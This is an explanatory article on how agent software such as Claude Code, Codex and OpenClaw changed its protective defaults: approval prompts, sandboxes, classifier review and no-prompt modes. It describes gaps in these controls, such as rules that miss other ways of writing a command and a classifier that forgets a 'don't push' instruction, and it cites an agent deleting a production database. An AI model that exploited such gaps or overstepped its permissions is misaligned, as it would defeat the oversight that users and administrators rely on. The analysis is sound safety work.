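# Erosion of safe defaults across releases of agent software

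## What is a safe default, and what counts as weakening one?

Agent software uses a language model to carry out tasks on a computer, such as running commands, editing files and calling online services. Examples include coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and personal assistants that handle mail and files. These programs act with their user's access, so vendors ship most of them with protective settings. A default is the setting that applies when the user has configured nothing. A safe default blocks a potentially harmful action, confines it, or requires the user's approval first. A new release erodes a safe default if it leaves a user who has configured nothing with less protection than before, whether or not the vendor announces the change.

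### How an agent acts

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code study of eleven agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, the program that connects the model to the computer. The model only produces text, so to act it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its inputs. In a coding agent, the most powerful tool is usually the shell, the text interface where a person would type commands. The harness runs the requested command and returns the output to the model as text. The model then writes its next call, and this repeats until the task is finished or the harness reaches a limit.

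Protections against harmful actions therefore sit in the harness, or below it in the operating system. Harnesses vary widely in how much protection they provide. Mini-SWE-Agent, the smallest program in the study, has about 100 lines of code, a single shell tool, and no safety controls beyond a cap on cost and steps. Codex has policy rules, a second model that reviews approval requests, and a sandbox for each of three operating systems. Yet on a standard benchmark of software bugs, Mini-SWE-Agent's developers report results in the same range as those of far larger systems. The figures are self-reported and come from different models and dates, but they suggest that the protective layers contribute little to performance, so users may see no loss in performance if a vendor weakens them.

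### One command through the layers

Git keeps a project's version history, and the command `git push` uploads recorded changes to a remote repository, such as one on GitHub, where colleagues and sometimes automatic deployment systems pick them up. Developers run it many times a week, but it needs network access, uses the developer's credentials and is awkward to undo.

An approval prompt asks the user to allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it. A permission mode is a product setting that determines which actions the agent may take without asking. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, Claude Code's Manual mode requires approval for every shell command except a built-in set of read-only ones, so a `git push` waits until the user has seen the command and answered yes or no. Most prompts also offer "yes, and don't ask again" for commands of the same form, and some offer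 to switch to a mode with fewer prompts.

The "don't ask again" answer creates an allow rule, a stored instruction that lets a class of commands run without a prompt. Claude Code saves the rule at the root of the repository and applies it to every later session there, so a single answer can allow pushes for months. Rules can also add restrictions. An ask rule forces a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the command. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a catalogue of design decisions for agent software, argues that no later layer should be able to turn a refusal into permission, and that an allow rule in a project's own files should take effect only after the person has trusted the folder. Otherwise, anyone who publishes a repository could ship permissions with the code. All these rules match the command as written, but a shell accepts many ways of writing the same action, so a rule can miss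 some of them.

A sandbox is a limit, enforced by the operating system, on which files and network addresses the agent's commands can reach, so it does not depend on reading the command. By default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can write to the current project folder and temporary directories but has no network access. The `.git` folder, where Git keeps its records, is read-only. Inside the sandbox, Git therefore cannot record a new commit or push to the remote. Codex can ask the user for approval to act outside the sandbox. If the user has turned prompts off but kept the sandbox, the push fails.

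A network block can be total, as in that default, or it can use a list of addresses. Codex has a filter that allows only listed hosts, but a user who turns the network on without it gets unrestricted outbound access. Even the filter is coarse for this command, because an entry for github.com allows access to everyone's repositories as well as the developer's own.

In classifier review, a second model, rather than the user, allows or blocks each action. Claude Code's auto mode lets an ordinary push to the working repository run without a prompt, even to the main branch. The classifier blocks force pushes (which overwrite history on the remote), pushes that would send secrets out, and pushes to third-party repositories the user has not named. It judges a push to a branch with a name like `production` separately. It also treats "don't push" from the user in the conversation as grounds to block.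 But it rereads the conversation at every check, so the instruction lapses if the harness condenses a long session and drops the message. Anthropic recommends a deny rule to users who need a hard guarantee. Codex also has a reviewing model, which is off by default and reviews only actions that already need approval, such as requests to leave the sandbox.

Managed settings are those that an organisation's administrator fixes and individual users cannot override. An administrator can use them to switch off auto mode for a whole company. Sessions that would have started in auto mode then start in Manual, and a person must again approve the push. Feature flags give the vendor a similar power. They are switches on the vendor's server that change how installed software behaves without a new release.

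Bypass mode, often called YOLO mode, is a permission mode in which nearly all actions run without a prompt or review. In Codex it also removes the sandbox. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* reports that the sandbox is also removed in the harnesses tested with such a mode, and warns that any injected instruction then runs with the user's full permissions. An injected instruction is text planted in a file or web page that the model mistakes for a request from its user. The safer design skips the prompts but keeps the sandbox and the rules that block some actions outright. Claude Code keeps a little of this protection, since its deny rules still apply in bypass mode.

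### Two principles that pull apart

Saltzer and Schroeder argued for refusing access by default in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). One of the paper's eight design principles is fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." They reasoned that if a system refuses everything not expressly permitted, a mistake usually causes a wrongful refusal, which the user notices at once. If it permits everything not expressly excluded, a mistake causes a wrongful permission, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

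Both designs appear in the walkthrough above. Manual mode relies on permission, so a harmless command missing from the read-only list causes one needless prompt. A classifier with a list of things to block relies more on exclusion, so a harmful command that matches none of its rules may run without a prompt. Saltzer and Schroeder's argument also applies to how defaults change over time, though they did not extend it that far. Users complain when a default is too strict but mostly don't report one that is too loose until it causes an accident, so most reports that reach a maintainer favour loosening it.

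Psychological acceptability, another of the eight, requires an interface easy enough that users "routinely and automatically apply the protection mechanisms correctly". An approval prompt resembles what the paper's glossary calls a "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which creates an opportunity for human judgment. Agents ask for that judgment very often. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, note that a single request to rework a login module can trigger dozens of prompts. Users then pay less attention to the prompts, which is called approval fatigue. If a user presses "yes" without reading, the default still formally refuses access without approval, but it fails the principle of psychological acceptability because the user isn't applying the protection correctly.

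Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial products and found that they tended towards one of two extremes, either frequent prompts or automatic review with little transparency or user control. A sandbox eases the conflict, because commands that stay inside it need no prompt, but a push has to leave it. Ruohonen (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed 148 earlier papers on safe and secure defaults and found little traditional empirical evidence for the principle, which engineers had extended from access control to almost every kind of computing.

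### Why the starting setting matters

Defaults matter because, as psychology gives good reason to think, users don't change every setting they dislike. In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. One group had to opt in, another had to opt out, and a third had to choose with no default. People could change their answer with a mouse click, yet 42 percent agreed under opt-in, compared with 82 percent under opt-out and 79 percent with no default. National registers showed a wider gap, from 4 to 28 percent in four European countries with opt-in rules and from 86 to almost 100 percent in seven with opt-out rules. Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues repeated the study in *Defaults versus framing* (2023), and FORRT's *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists the attempt as successful.

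Agreeing to donate does not always lead to a donation, though. In Johnson and Goldstein's regression, an opt-out rule was associated with a rise in actual donors from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people, about 16 percent. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review of the field, treats presumed consent as one factor among many. Agents are likely to show the same gap, with a looser default raising the number of people exposed far more reliably than the number harmed.

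Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 default studies with 73,675 participants in 2019. The average effect was d = 0.68 (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), where d is the difference between groups in standard deviations. In *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, published in Behavioral Scientist, the researchers explain that this means people choosing between two options choose the preselected one 27 percent more. But several studies found no significant effect, and two found a negative one. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) points out that the meta-analysis had an I² of 98 percent, which means that nearly all the variation between results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance.

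Defaults had a larger effect in the pooled studies when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo. An agent's factory settings plausibly count as both, since they come from the company that built the tool. But developers routinely change settings at work, and a prompt that interrupts them every few minutes gives them a reason to change the default that people on a donor register don't have. The effect on agent users could be well below the average in those studies, and it probably differs between professional programmers and people who installed an assistant to sort their mail.

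### Where products start

Wang and colleagues classify agent products by their default stance as of April 2026, meaning what each product does before the user configures it. A default-open product allows everything until the user restricts it. Their example is Aider, a coding agent with no sandbox. A default-partial product gates dangerous actions and allows common ones, as Claude Code did with its prompts. A default-closed product denies actions until someone permits them. They put Codex, with its sandbox, in this group, along with Google's coding agent Gemini CLI in its restricted mode. Some products have different defaults at different layers. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, denies actions at the agent level but does not restrict tools inside its sandbox.

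The classification is useful shorthand but needs care. Wang and colleagues also label the YOLO mode of GitHub's Copilot CLI "open", although it is not a default because users have to switch it on. "Closed" is relative too, because Codex edits files and runs commands in the project folder without asking. Wang and colleagues blame default-open designs for every public incident in their collection, yet they trace the one they name, the deletion of a production database by Replit's agent in July 2025, to an over-broad sandbox configuration. A product can also lose a protection and keep its label, so finding erosion requires a more detailed measure.

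### The before-and-after test

Software defaults change all the time, so a changed default is not by itself evidence of erosion. *An Evolutionary Study of Configuration Design and Implementation in Cloud Systems* (2021) counted 56 code changes that altered 81 default values in large server programs. For 10 of 32 numeric settings, developers changed the default to fix a failure in production, often without much confidence in the new value. Most changes to defaults have to be classified before anyone can call them a trend.

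A tester can detect erosion by comparing what an unconfigured installation lets the agent do before and after an update. The tester installs both releases on clean machines, gives each agent the same list of actions, and records whether each action runs, waits for the user's approval, goes to a classifier or fails. If a code push waited for approval in the old release but runs with no check in the new one, the default has eroded.

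If a classifier now checks the push instead of the user, the change substitutes one protection for another, so its net effect has to be measured. Switching from Manual to auto mode in Claude Code removes the prompt for an ordinary push but blocks a force push that a tired user might have approved. Which mode is safer depends on how often users and the classifier each catch bad pushes, and a list of settings doesn't include those rates.

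Users loosening their own settings is different from a release weakening the default. A developer who chose "don't ask again" for pushes has less protection than the default gives, but no release removed it. Wang and colleagues call the gradual widening of permissions "scope creep" and found only two products with any support for narrowing them again. Such loosening can make a vendor's later removal of a prompt look harmless, because users who had already switched it off lose nothing, even though users who kept the default lose protection.

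Weakening can take at least six forms, and the test does not catch them equally well. The examples below concern an invented agent, Heron.

| Form | Invented example | Does the test catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The default value flips | Heron 2 starts with network access on; Heron 1 started with it off. | Yes |
| The strict option disappears | Heron 2 drops the setting "ask before every command". | Only if that setting was the default |
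| A prompt gains a timeout | After 60 seconds without an answer, Heron 2 goes ahead. | Only if the tester leaves a prompt unanswered |
| More actions count as safe | `git push` joins the commands that Heron 2 runs without asking. | Yes, if the list of actions includes a push |
| The prompt offers a looser mode | Heron 2 adds the button "Yes, and stop asking". | No; nothing changes until the user presses it |
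| A new feature arrives outside the old protection | Heron 2 gains a web browser, but its sandbox covers only shell commands. | Only if the tester adds browser actions to the list |

The button is hard to classify. Users who haven't configured anything have the same protection as before it was added, but they can now give up that protection with one keystroke. This is not erosion on the strict definition, but the button belongs on the list because it lets users loosen their protection faster.

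"Unconfigured" also needs a precise definition, because one product can have several defaults at once. Codex recommends a writable workspace in a folder under version control and read-only access elsewhere. Claude Code's starting mode has varied with the version, the subscription plan and whether a person or a script launched the session, and Anthropic can turn auto mode off from its servers. A fair comparison holds all of these fixed. It also uses fresh installations, because an upgraded one may keep old settings. For example, a Claude Code user whose personal settings already name a different starting mode generally keeps it when the built-in default changes, though on some plans the program shows a one-time prompt offering to switch.

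## Which way have the defaults of agent products moved?

According to their release notes and documentation from mid-2025 to November 2026, Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw all now show fewer approval prompts to users who configure nothing. But over the same period, the vendors tightened many of the limits that work without a prompt, such as sandboxes, checks on plugins and rules about which folders an agent may trust.

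### Claude Code: from prompts to a classifier

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced auto mode on 24 March 2026, described the program's defaults at the time as "purposefully conservative", with a prompt before every file write and shell command. Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions, began as an opt-in preview, available first to Team customers. Developers had to start the program with a special flag and then select the mode, and in the desktop app it was off by default. Anthropic warned that the classifier might still allow some risky actions and recommended using the mode in isolated environments.

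Less than five months later, Anthropic made auto mode the default. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Anthropic justified the switch with tests in which the classifier caught more dangerous commands than human reviewers did. The announcement no longer advised using an isolated environment and recommended only that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

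This substitution affects users differently. In auto mode, Claude Code sets aside any allow rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, such as a rule that permits every Python command. The August change therefore added a check for users who had stored such a rule, but removed one for users who had stored none and read each prompt carefully. The program returns to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

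The new default spread in stages. In August, Anthropic left auto mode opt-in for Enterprise customers and people using its models through the API or a cloud provider, to give administrators time to review the change, and planned to extend the default to them within about a month. According to Anthropic's documentation, version 2.1.283 made auto mode the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code, on every plan and provider. A changelog entry of 4 November refers back to version 2.1.288, so version 2.1.283 was out by then. In a 22 October update to the August announcement, Anthropic said that most other Claude apps would follow the next week on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

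Some users still start in Manual mode. The built-in auto default requires at least version 2.1.228 on macOS and Linux or 2.1.233 on Windows, so anyone who never updated still gets the prompts. Users in organisations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health data law, also start in Manual, but they can switch to auto mode or bypass mode. Their terminal sessions show the key combination for switching to auto.

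Claude Code's defaults for runs without a person present became stricter. From version 2.1.302, a scripted run with no permission mode set starts in Manual, and Claude Code denies any call that needs approval unless a rule or another program grants it. Before that version, such a run could start in auto mode if it did not fetch feature flags, for example because the user had turned off usage reporting, so two scripts that looked the same could start under different protections.

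Anthropic also made it easier to leave Manual mode. Since version 2.1.247, the prompt for a shell command has offered "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which approves the command and moves the whole session to classifier review. Manual was still the default for Enterprise and API users when this option was added. Since 2.1.283, most people who see it are in Manual because they or their organisation chose it. The option does not appear on prompts required by the user's own ask rules, since auto mode would still show those.

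Smaller changes arrive every few days, some tightening the defaults and others loosening them. Anthropic's (2026) changelog for Claude Code lists more tightening than loosening from 30 October to 10 November, by a rough count. The agent's file tools began to ask before editing the local copy of an organisation's managed settings. Claude Code also began to apply the same path checks to `/bin/cp` as to `cp`, which closed one of the gaps left by rules that match a command as written. When a user adds a folder to a session, Claude Code now waits for that folder's trust dialog before registering any plugin sources from it. If auto mode runs with feature flags off and the server cannot check an action, the program now asks or refuses instead of falling back on its built-in classifier.

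In the same fortnight, Anthropic loosened the permissions for "mods", extensions to Claude Code that Claude can write during a session. On 9 November it changed the program so that mods turn on without asking the user in auto and bypass modes, even where an administrator has forbidden commands outside the sandbox. A mod's own tool calls also stopped raising permission prompts, even those required by the user's ask rules, although deny rules and organisation policy still apply. The first change applies only in two modes, but auto had by then become the starting mode for nearly everyone, so users who kept the default settings lost a prompt.

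On 3 November Anthropic added another prompt, which asked before a web or shell call sent the user's account email address to the network. On 9 November it replaced the prompt with a much narrower automatic refusal, which covers only shell commands that contain the address and also set a User-Agent, the label a program uses to identify itself to a website. According to the entry, Anthropic made the change because other commands and scheduled runs had been stopping at the prompt.

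### Codex: a steady boundary with fewer questions inside it

Codex's default sandbox has barely changed. According to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (15 September 2025), the agent ran by default in a sandbox without network access, both on the user's machine and in OpenAI's cloud. OpenAI's documentation from May 2026 describes the same default, with writes confined to the current workspace.

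The user now sees less of what the agent does inside the boundary. Codex once had an approval policy that let it run only known-safe read commands without asking. Bolin (2025) renamed this policy "untrusted" on 24 June 2025, arguing that "trusted" fits commands better than "safe", as recorded in *core-agent-ide/codex-rs*, a mirror of the Codex source code. An older README in a copy of the repository shows that OpenAI then made "untrusted" and a read-only sandbox the default.

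By May 2026 OpenAI recommended different settings for any folder under version control, with a writable workspace and an "on-request" policy that requires approval only when the agent needs to go beyond the sandbox. The change probably dates from around September 2025, when OpenAI reduced the approval modes to three levels, one of which gave full access to the workspace. Developers who accept the recommendation give the agent more freedom, but it still runs in a sandbox.

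OpenAI then removed the strict option. Crosley (2026), in *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired*, traces the removal to pull request 39630, a proposed code change that OpenAI merged on 20 August 2026 and released the same day in version 0.149.0. Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.149.0-alpha.4* (2026) lists the removal in a test version from that morning. When Crosley tried the old setting on version 0.149.1, Codex would not start and showed an error message with instructions to remove the setting, so anyone who had configured the policy would notice that it was gone.

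What such a user lost depends on the sandbox. The change most affected people who let Codex write to the workspace but wanted to see its commands before they ran. The comparison below is inferred from OpenAI's descriptions of the two policies, with a writable workspace and the network off in both cases.

| Action by the agent | "untrusted" | "on-request" |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a file with a known-safe command | Runs | Runs |
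| Edits a project file with its editing tool | Runs | Runs |
| Runs a script that rewrites files in the project | Asks first | Runs inside the sandbox |
| Runs the project's own test program | Asks first | Runs inside the sandbox |
| Pushes code to a remote repository | Asks first | Asks first, because the push needs the network |

Users therefore lose the chance to read a command before it changes project files or runs the project's code. File edits are not affected, because "untrusted" already allowed them when the workspace was writable. Vaughan writes in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* that the policy asked before every write, but OpenAI's table of settings contradicts this. The sandbox still keeps the agent's commands off the network and away from the records in the `.git` folder, so committed work should survive a bad command, though uncommitted work might not.

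People who had combined "untrusted" with full access lost much more. Crosley points out that OpenAI's documentation gives two examples of triggers for an "on-request" prompt, leaving the sandbox and using the network, and that full access removes both. Some prompts remain, such as those from rules the user has written, but users can no longer give the agent full access and still be asked before each risky command.

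Nothing replaces the policy exactly. OpenAI documents a "granular" setting with five categories of prompt, but these are based on the prompt's source, such as a sandbox request or a plugin-like skill, and none covers commands that change state inside the workspace. Crosley recommends writing rules that force a prompt before particular commands, such as any that begin with `git push`, but the user has to think of each command in advance. OpenAI also labels the rules experimental and says they apply to commands that run outside the sandbox, so they may not restore a prompt for a script that stays inside it. A read-only sandbox with "on-request" is simpler, but then Codex also asks about file edits.

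The same pull request also tightened a setting in a way that may come closer to the old behaviour. Codex lets a user mark a project, as distinct from a policy, as untrusted. Codex used to run known-safe commands in these projects without asking. OpenAI deleted the list of known-safe commands, so Codex now asks before every command there unless a rule allows it. A cautious user could mark a project as untrusted and get more prompts than under the old policy, including for harmless reads. Codex also ignores an untrusted project's own configuration, which not every user will want.

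The removal takes away a careful user's means of being stricter than the default, but it is not erosion by the before-and-after test, because "on-request" was already the default. OpenAI gave little notice for a change of that kind. The only mention Crosley found in the release notes was the pull request's title, and on 25 August the company's security page still showed "untrusted" in its example configuration.

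Two other options disappeared around the same time, with less effect on protection. Codex no longer accepts the "on-failure" policy, which asked for approval after a command had failed in the sandbox. The other option, the `--full-auto` flag, was much less dangerous than it sounds. In March 2026 OpenAI defined it as shorthand for a writable workspace with "on-request" approvals, the combination it recommended for version-controlled folders.

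Vaughan gives two accounts of when the flag was removed. In *Codex CLI v0.147.0*, Vaughan (2026) dates the removal to the 7 August release, but a later article by Vaughan places the final removal in a test version of 0.152.0. Either way, dropping the flag's name did not make an interactive session safer.

The clearer tightening in Codex concerns boundaries and trust:

- In October 2025, version 0.47.0 added a confirmation step before a user can enable full access, as NewReleases' *github openai/codex rust-v0.47.0* records. The same release added what its notes call "dangerous auto-approval" for scripted runs.
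- Version 0.147.0, from August 2026, blocks the use of credentials in repositories that the user has not trusted. It also added a flag that passes approval decisions to a reviewing model for users who want that.
- Vaughan reports that from version 0.150.0 the Linux and Windows sandboxes block a path when they cannot work out which rule applies to it. Earlier versions let the access through, though the macOS sandbox already blocked it.
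- According to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a compilation of OpenAI's notices, version 0.169.0 of 13 November keeps a project's configuration switched off during scripted runs in untrusted directories, even when the user has made the workspace writable. The same goes for MCP servers, which are programs that give an agent extra tools. To save trust in a project, the user must now pass an explicit flag.

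### OpenClaw: no prompts for host commands

OpenClaw numbers its releases by date, and two that came out within three days of each other changed its defaults in opposite directions. The release of 31 March 2026 tightened several of them. NewReleases' *npm openclaw 2026.3.31*, a copy of the project's release notes, lists these changes under "Breaking", a heading for changes that may stop an existing setup from working. OpenClaw scans a plugin's code when the user installs it. If the scan finds something critical or fails, the installation now stops unless the user overrides it with a flag whose name begins with "dangerously". Commands on a node, meaning another device connected to OpenClaw, stay off until the owner approves it. Programs on the same machine as OpenClaw must now present a token, where OpenClaw used to trust them automatically.

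On 2 April, the project turned off approval prompts by default for commands on the host, the machine running OpenClaw or one of its nodes. NewReleases' *npm openclaw 2026.4.2* lists the change as "make gateway/node host exec default to YOLO mode", which means that the default settings give commands full permission and don't ask the user for approval. This is the clearest case of erosion in the three products, because no classifier replaced the prompts.

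The entry is fifth in a list headed "Changes", between a voice-assistant feature for Android and an adjustment to how OpenClaw communicates with model providers. The "Breaking" section of the same release lists the new location of some web search settings.

That placement follows from the usual meaning of "breaking". A stricter default can stop an existing setup from working, so it may come with a warning, whereas removing a prompt doesn't stop anything from working. Someone who reads only the warnings before updating, which is reasonable with a long changelog, would have learned on 31 March about the stricter plugin installs and node approvals, but not about several smaller tightenings listed under "Fixes". They would also have missed the loosening on 2 April.

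How much the new default exposes a user depends on where commands run. Unless configured otherwise, OpenClaw sends commands to a sandbox when one is available and otherwise to the gateway, the machine that runs OpenClaw itself. A user who has set up a sandbox still has its protection, but without one, the agent's commands run directly on the gateway with no prompt.

In April, Wang and colleagues classified OpenClaw as denying actions at the agent level. That is hard to reconcile with this default, though their classification may describe a different layer or an earlier release.

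OpenClaw had also been inspecting Python and Node scripts before running them, and rejecting commands that feed a script straight into the interpreter. Later that month it ended those rejections in no-prompt mode, a change that NewReleases' *npm openclaw 2026.4.20* lists under "Fixes". It did fix a problem for users whose scripts had stopped working. In May, OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* documentation for version 2026.5.7 stated that "YOLO is the default host behavior unless you tighten it explicitly."

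The project has since tightened some of the settings around that default. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* for version 2026.6.9, OpenClaw blocks a command that needs approval if nobody can be reached to give it, unless the owner has chosen otherwise. In a July upgrade note, OpenClaw tells owners of machines without a screen interface to set the permissive value themselves if they want to keep running without prompts. This affects only commands that need approval.

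OpenClaw also built a reviewed mode, and its *Safer Than YOLO* explains why the maintainers were leaving it optional. Commands on an approved list run immediately, and a model reviews the rest. The model may allow a single low-risk command, and anything doubtful goes to a person. The maintainers wrote that they were "not changing the default today" but would consider it if the mode proved useful. If they do change it, model review will make OpenClaw's default stricter. In Claude Code, the same kind of mechanism replaced a human approval, so whether model review is stricter or looser depends on what the product did before.

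The August release again moved in both directions. OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* describes four levels of access that an owner can set for each session, from read-only to full, with full access reserved for administrators. Existing sessions without such a level kept their previous setting, so the new control alone gave them no extra protection. The release also made OpenClaw automatically approve nodes on a private network by default, once it has verified their identity over SSH, a protocol for logging in to another machine. An owner who wants to approve every node by hand, as the March release required, now has to switch that feature off.

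### The changes in order

The table covers changes that affect a default or remove a protective option. The last column shows where users could learn of each change.

| Product | Version | Date | Change | Direction | Notice to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Not known | Probably by September 2025 | Recommended setup for version-controlled folders stops asking about commands inside the workspace | Looser | Documentation |
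| Codex | 0.47.0 | October 2025 | Confirmation before full access | Tighter | Release notes |
| Claude Code | Preview | 24 March 2026 | Auto mode becomes available | Default unchanged | Blog post |
| OpenClaw | 2026.3.31 | 31 March 2026 | Plugin installs fail closed; node commands wait for approval | Tighter | Release notes, "Breaking" |
| OpenClaw | 2026.4.2 | 2 April 2026 | Host commands run without prompts | Looser | Release notes, "Changes" |
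| OpenClaw | 2026.4.20 | April 2026 | No-prompt mode stops rejecting some scripts | Looser | Release notes, "Fixes" |
| OpenClaw | By 2026.6.9 | By June 2026 | Commands that need approval fail if nobody can answer | Tighter | Documentation |
| OpenClaw | 2026.8.1 | August 2026 | Automatic node approval after an SSH identity check | Substitution | Release notes |
| Codex | 0.147.0 | 7 August 2026 | No credentials in untrusted repositories | Tighter | Release notes |
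| Claude Code | 2.1.228 or later | 14 August 2026 | Auto mode is the default on Pro, Max and Team | Substitution | Blog post a week ahead; notice in the product |
| Codex | 0.149.0 | 20 August 2026 | "untrusted" policy removed | Default unchanged, strict option lost | Title in release notes; error at launch |
| Codex | 0.149.0 | 20 August 2026 | Prompt before every command in untrusted projects | Tighter | Pull request |
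| Codex | 0.150.0 | Late August 2026 | Linux and Windows sandboxes block paths they cannot evaluate | Tighter | Reported by Vaughan |
| Claude Code | 2.1.247 | By early November 2026 | Shell prompts offer a switch to auto mode | Default unchanged, easier to leave | Documentation |
| Claude Code | 2.1.283 | By early November 2026 | Auto mode is the default on all plans and providers | Substitution | Plan in the August blog post; documentation |
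| Other Claude apps | Not known | Late October 2026 | Auto mode is the default in most apps on Pro, Max and Team | Substitution | Update to the August blog post |
| Claude Code | 2.1.302 | Autumn 2026 | Scripted runs always start in Manual unless configured | Tighter | Documentation |
| Claude Code | Not known | 9 November 2026 | Mods that Claude writes turn on without asking in auto mode | Looser | Changelog |
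| Codex | 0.169.0 | 13 November 2026 | Scripted runs ignore project configuration in untrusted directories | Tighter | Release notes, "Bug Fixes" |

The changes differ enormously in how many users and commands they affect, so counting rows is a poor way to judge the overall direction. The move to auto mode changed how Claude Code handles almost every command for most of its users, while the confirmation before full access in Codex affects only people who were about to give up their protections. A tighter boundary also doesn't generally make up for a removed approval prompt. For example, a plugin scan will not stop an agent from deleting the wrong folder.

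### Gaps in the record

Release notes include only what a vendor chose to report. Releasebot's entries for Codex versions 0.167.1 and 0.169.1 describe no changes. Accidental weakening is even harder to trace, because it is recorded only when someone fixes it. In August 2026 OpenAI fixed a fault that had made resumed sessions silently use the current defaults instead of the user's earlier choices. In October it reported another fix to the permissions of resumed sessions. In November it fixed a fault that had let child threads, the side tasks an agent starts, lose their sandbox restrictions. Each of these protections had been missing for some users for an unknown time, but an account based on announcements would show only the improvement.

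Anthropic has used feature flags to introduce server-side classifier review gradually, so a user's protection on a given day depends on more than the version number. On 6 November Anthropic added a setting that stops the program from fetching flags and leaves each at its built-in value. A tester can use it to compare two releases on equal terms, but the comparison will cover only the built-in defaults, which may differ from what ordinary users have.

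The result also depends on which products were chosen. Codex and OpenClaw are open source, and Anthropic publishes an unusually detailed changelog, so small changes in either direction are visible in all three. Google's Gemini CLI, the Cursor editor, GitHub Copilot in VS Code and frameworks such as AutoGen and LangChain could have moved differently, and these three histories don't show how they moved. Products whose vendors publish little would be the hardest to assess, because a default could weaken without outsiders being able to tell.

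## Can a safeguard weaken without an announcement?

A safeguard can weaken unannounced even when the vendor publishes a detailed changelog. On 1 July 2026 Anthropic released a version of Claude Code that waited only 60 seconds for answers to the model's questions, and the release notes did not mention the change. Anthropic reversed the default about two days later. The developer who made the change then explained it in public, so the reasons are unusually clear.

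### The 60-second timer

Claude Code gives its model a tool called AskUserQuestion. When the model needs a decision from the user, it calls the tool with a question and a few possible answers, and the tool returns the user's choice. Approval prompts come from the harness rather than the model. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, a guide for developers who build the agent into their own programs, gives deleting files as an example of something that needs permission and choosing a database for a new project as an example of a question. According to the guide, the agent pauses in both cases until it gets a response.

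In version 2.1.198 of Claude Code, if a user did not answer the model's question within 60 seconds, the program sent the model a message saying that the user might be away from the keyboard and that it should proceed using its best judgment. nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK* (2026) summarises an analysis of the program's code by the developer Olaf Alders. The countdown appeared on screen only in the last 20 seconds. If a user had answered part of a multi-part question and then stepped away, the program submitted the partial answer and the model guessed the rest. The article's headline overstates the change, since the timer did not apply to permission prompts or plan approvals.

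Anthropic's release notes for that day, *v2.1.198*, list more than 30 changes but not the timer. One listed change is that background agents now commit, push and open a draft pull request when they finish certain coding work, "instead of stopping to ask". Since Anthropic announced the removal of that stop, its omission of the other looks more like an oversight than an attempt to hide the agent's growing independence. But readers had reason to expect an entry, because earlier changelogs had mentioned AskUserQuestion 15 times across 13 versions, by nocode.tech's count.

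On 2 July a user, Aleksey Nogin, reported the behaviour on GitHub as issue 73125. Within an hour, a commenter pointed out that users could control the timer with an environment variable (a named value that a program reads from the system it runs on) called `CLAUDE_AFK_TIMEOUT_MS`. Anthropic had not documented the variable or put an option in the settings menu, so users had to find the issue to learn about it. Version 2.1.199 came out while the issue was open, and its 24 release notes didn't mention the timer either. The issue eventually drew 384 thumbs-up reactions and 143 comments.

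Anthropic reversed the default in version 2.1.200, which Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.200 to v2.1.201 Major Updates* (2026) dates to 3 July. This time the change came first in the release notes. NewReleases' *anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200* records that questions would "no longer auto-continue by default", though users could choose a timeout. The options are 60 seconds, five minutes, ten minutes and never, which is the default. Tsukuboshi's *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* (2026) adds that the program reads this setting only from the user's personal settings file. A repository's settings file therefore cannot turn the timer on for everyone who opens the repository.

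The blog post *make claude code wait for your answer again* recommends setting the timeout to "never" and adds that this requires version 2.1.200 or later, but "never" was already the default on those versions. Either the writer had missed the reversal, or the timer was somehow still running on that installation.

Alders published the analysis on 17 July, and it was widely discussed on the forum Hacker News. Thariq, who maintains the question tool on the Claude Code team, apologized there. The timer was a response to users' complaints that questions were unexpectedly blocking long-running jobs, and feedback inside Anthropic had been good. Thariq wrote that the rollout should still have been opt-in and listed in the changelog, and added, "I did not really intend AskUserQuestion to be a safety gate", but acknowledged that it had become one for some users. When a commenter doubted that one person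 could have made the decision, Thariq answered, "I did make the decision, and shipped the PR."

The good internal feedback doesn't show that the default suited everyone else. As one person replied to Thariq, users outside Anthropic are unlikely to be as well equipped for long unsupervised runs. Anthropic's own developers may have seen the timer's benefits more often than its drawbacks.

Another commenter quoted a line about the incident, "Not every feature will necessarily appear in the changelog", and criticised Anthropic for not explaining why the changelog was no longer a complete record. If the line reflects Anthropic's practice, users can't assume their protection is unchanged just because the changelog doesn't mention a change.

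### When a question is the last stop

The exemption for permission prompts protected only people who still had those prompts. Suppose an agent asks whether to deploy a program to staging (a rehearsal copy) or production (the version customers use). The developer is away, so after a minute the model picks production. If deployment needs approval, the command still waits for the developer. If the developer has stored an allow rule for deployment or runs the agent in bypass mode, the command runs, because the question was the last point at which the agent would have waited.

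Users who had switched off approval prompts were the most exposed to the timer. Users who had kept the default settings were much less exposed, because Claude Code still started in Manual mode in early July. A tester comparing fresh installations would therefore have found only a small loss of protection.

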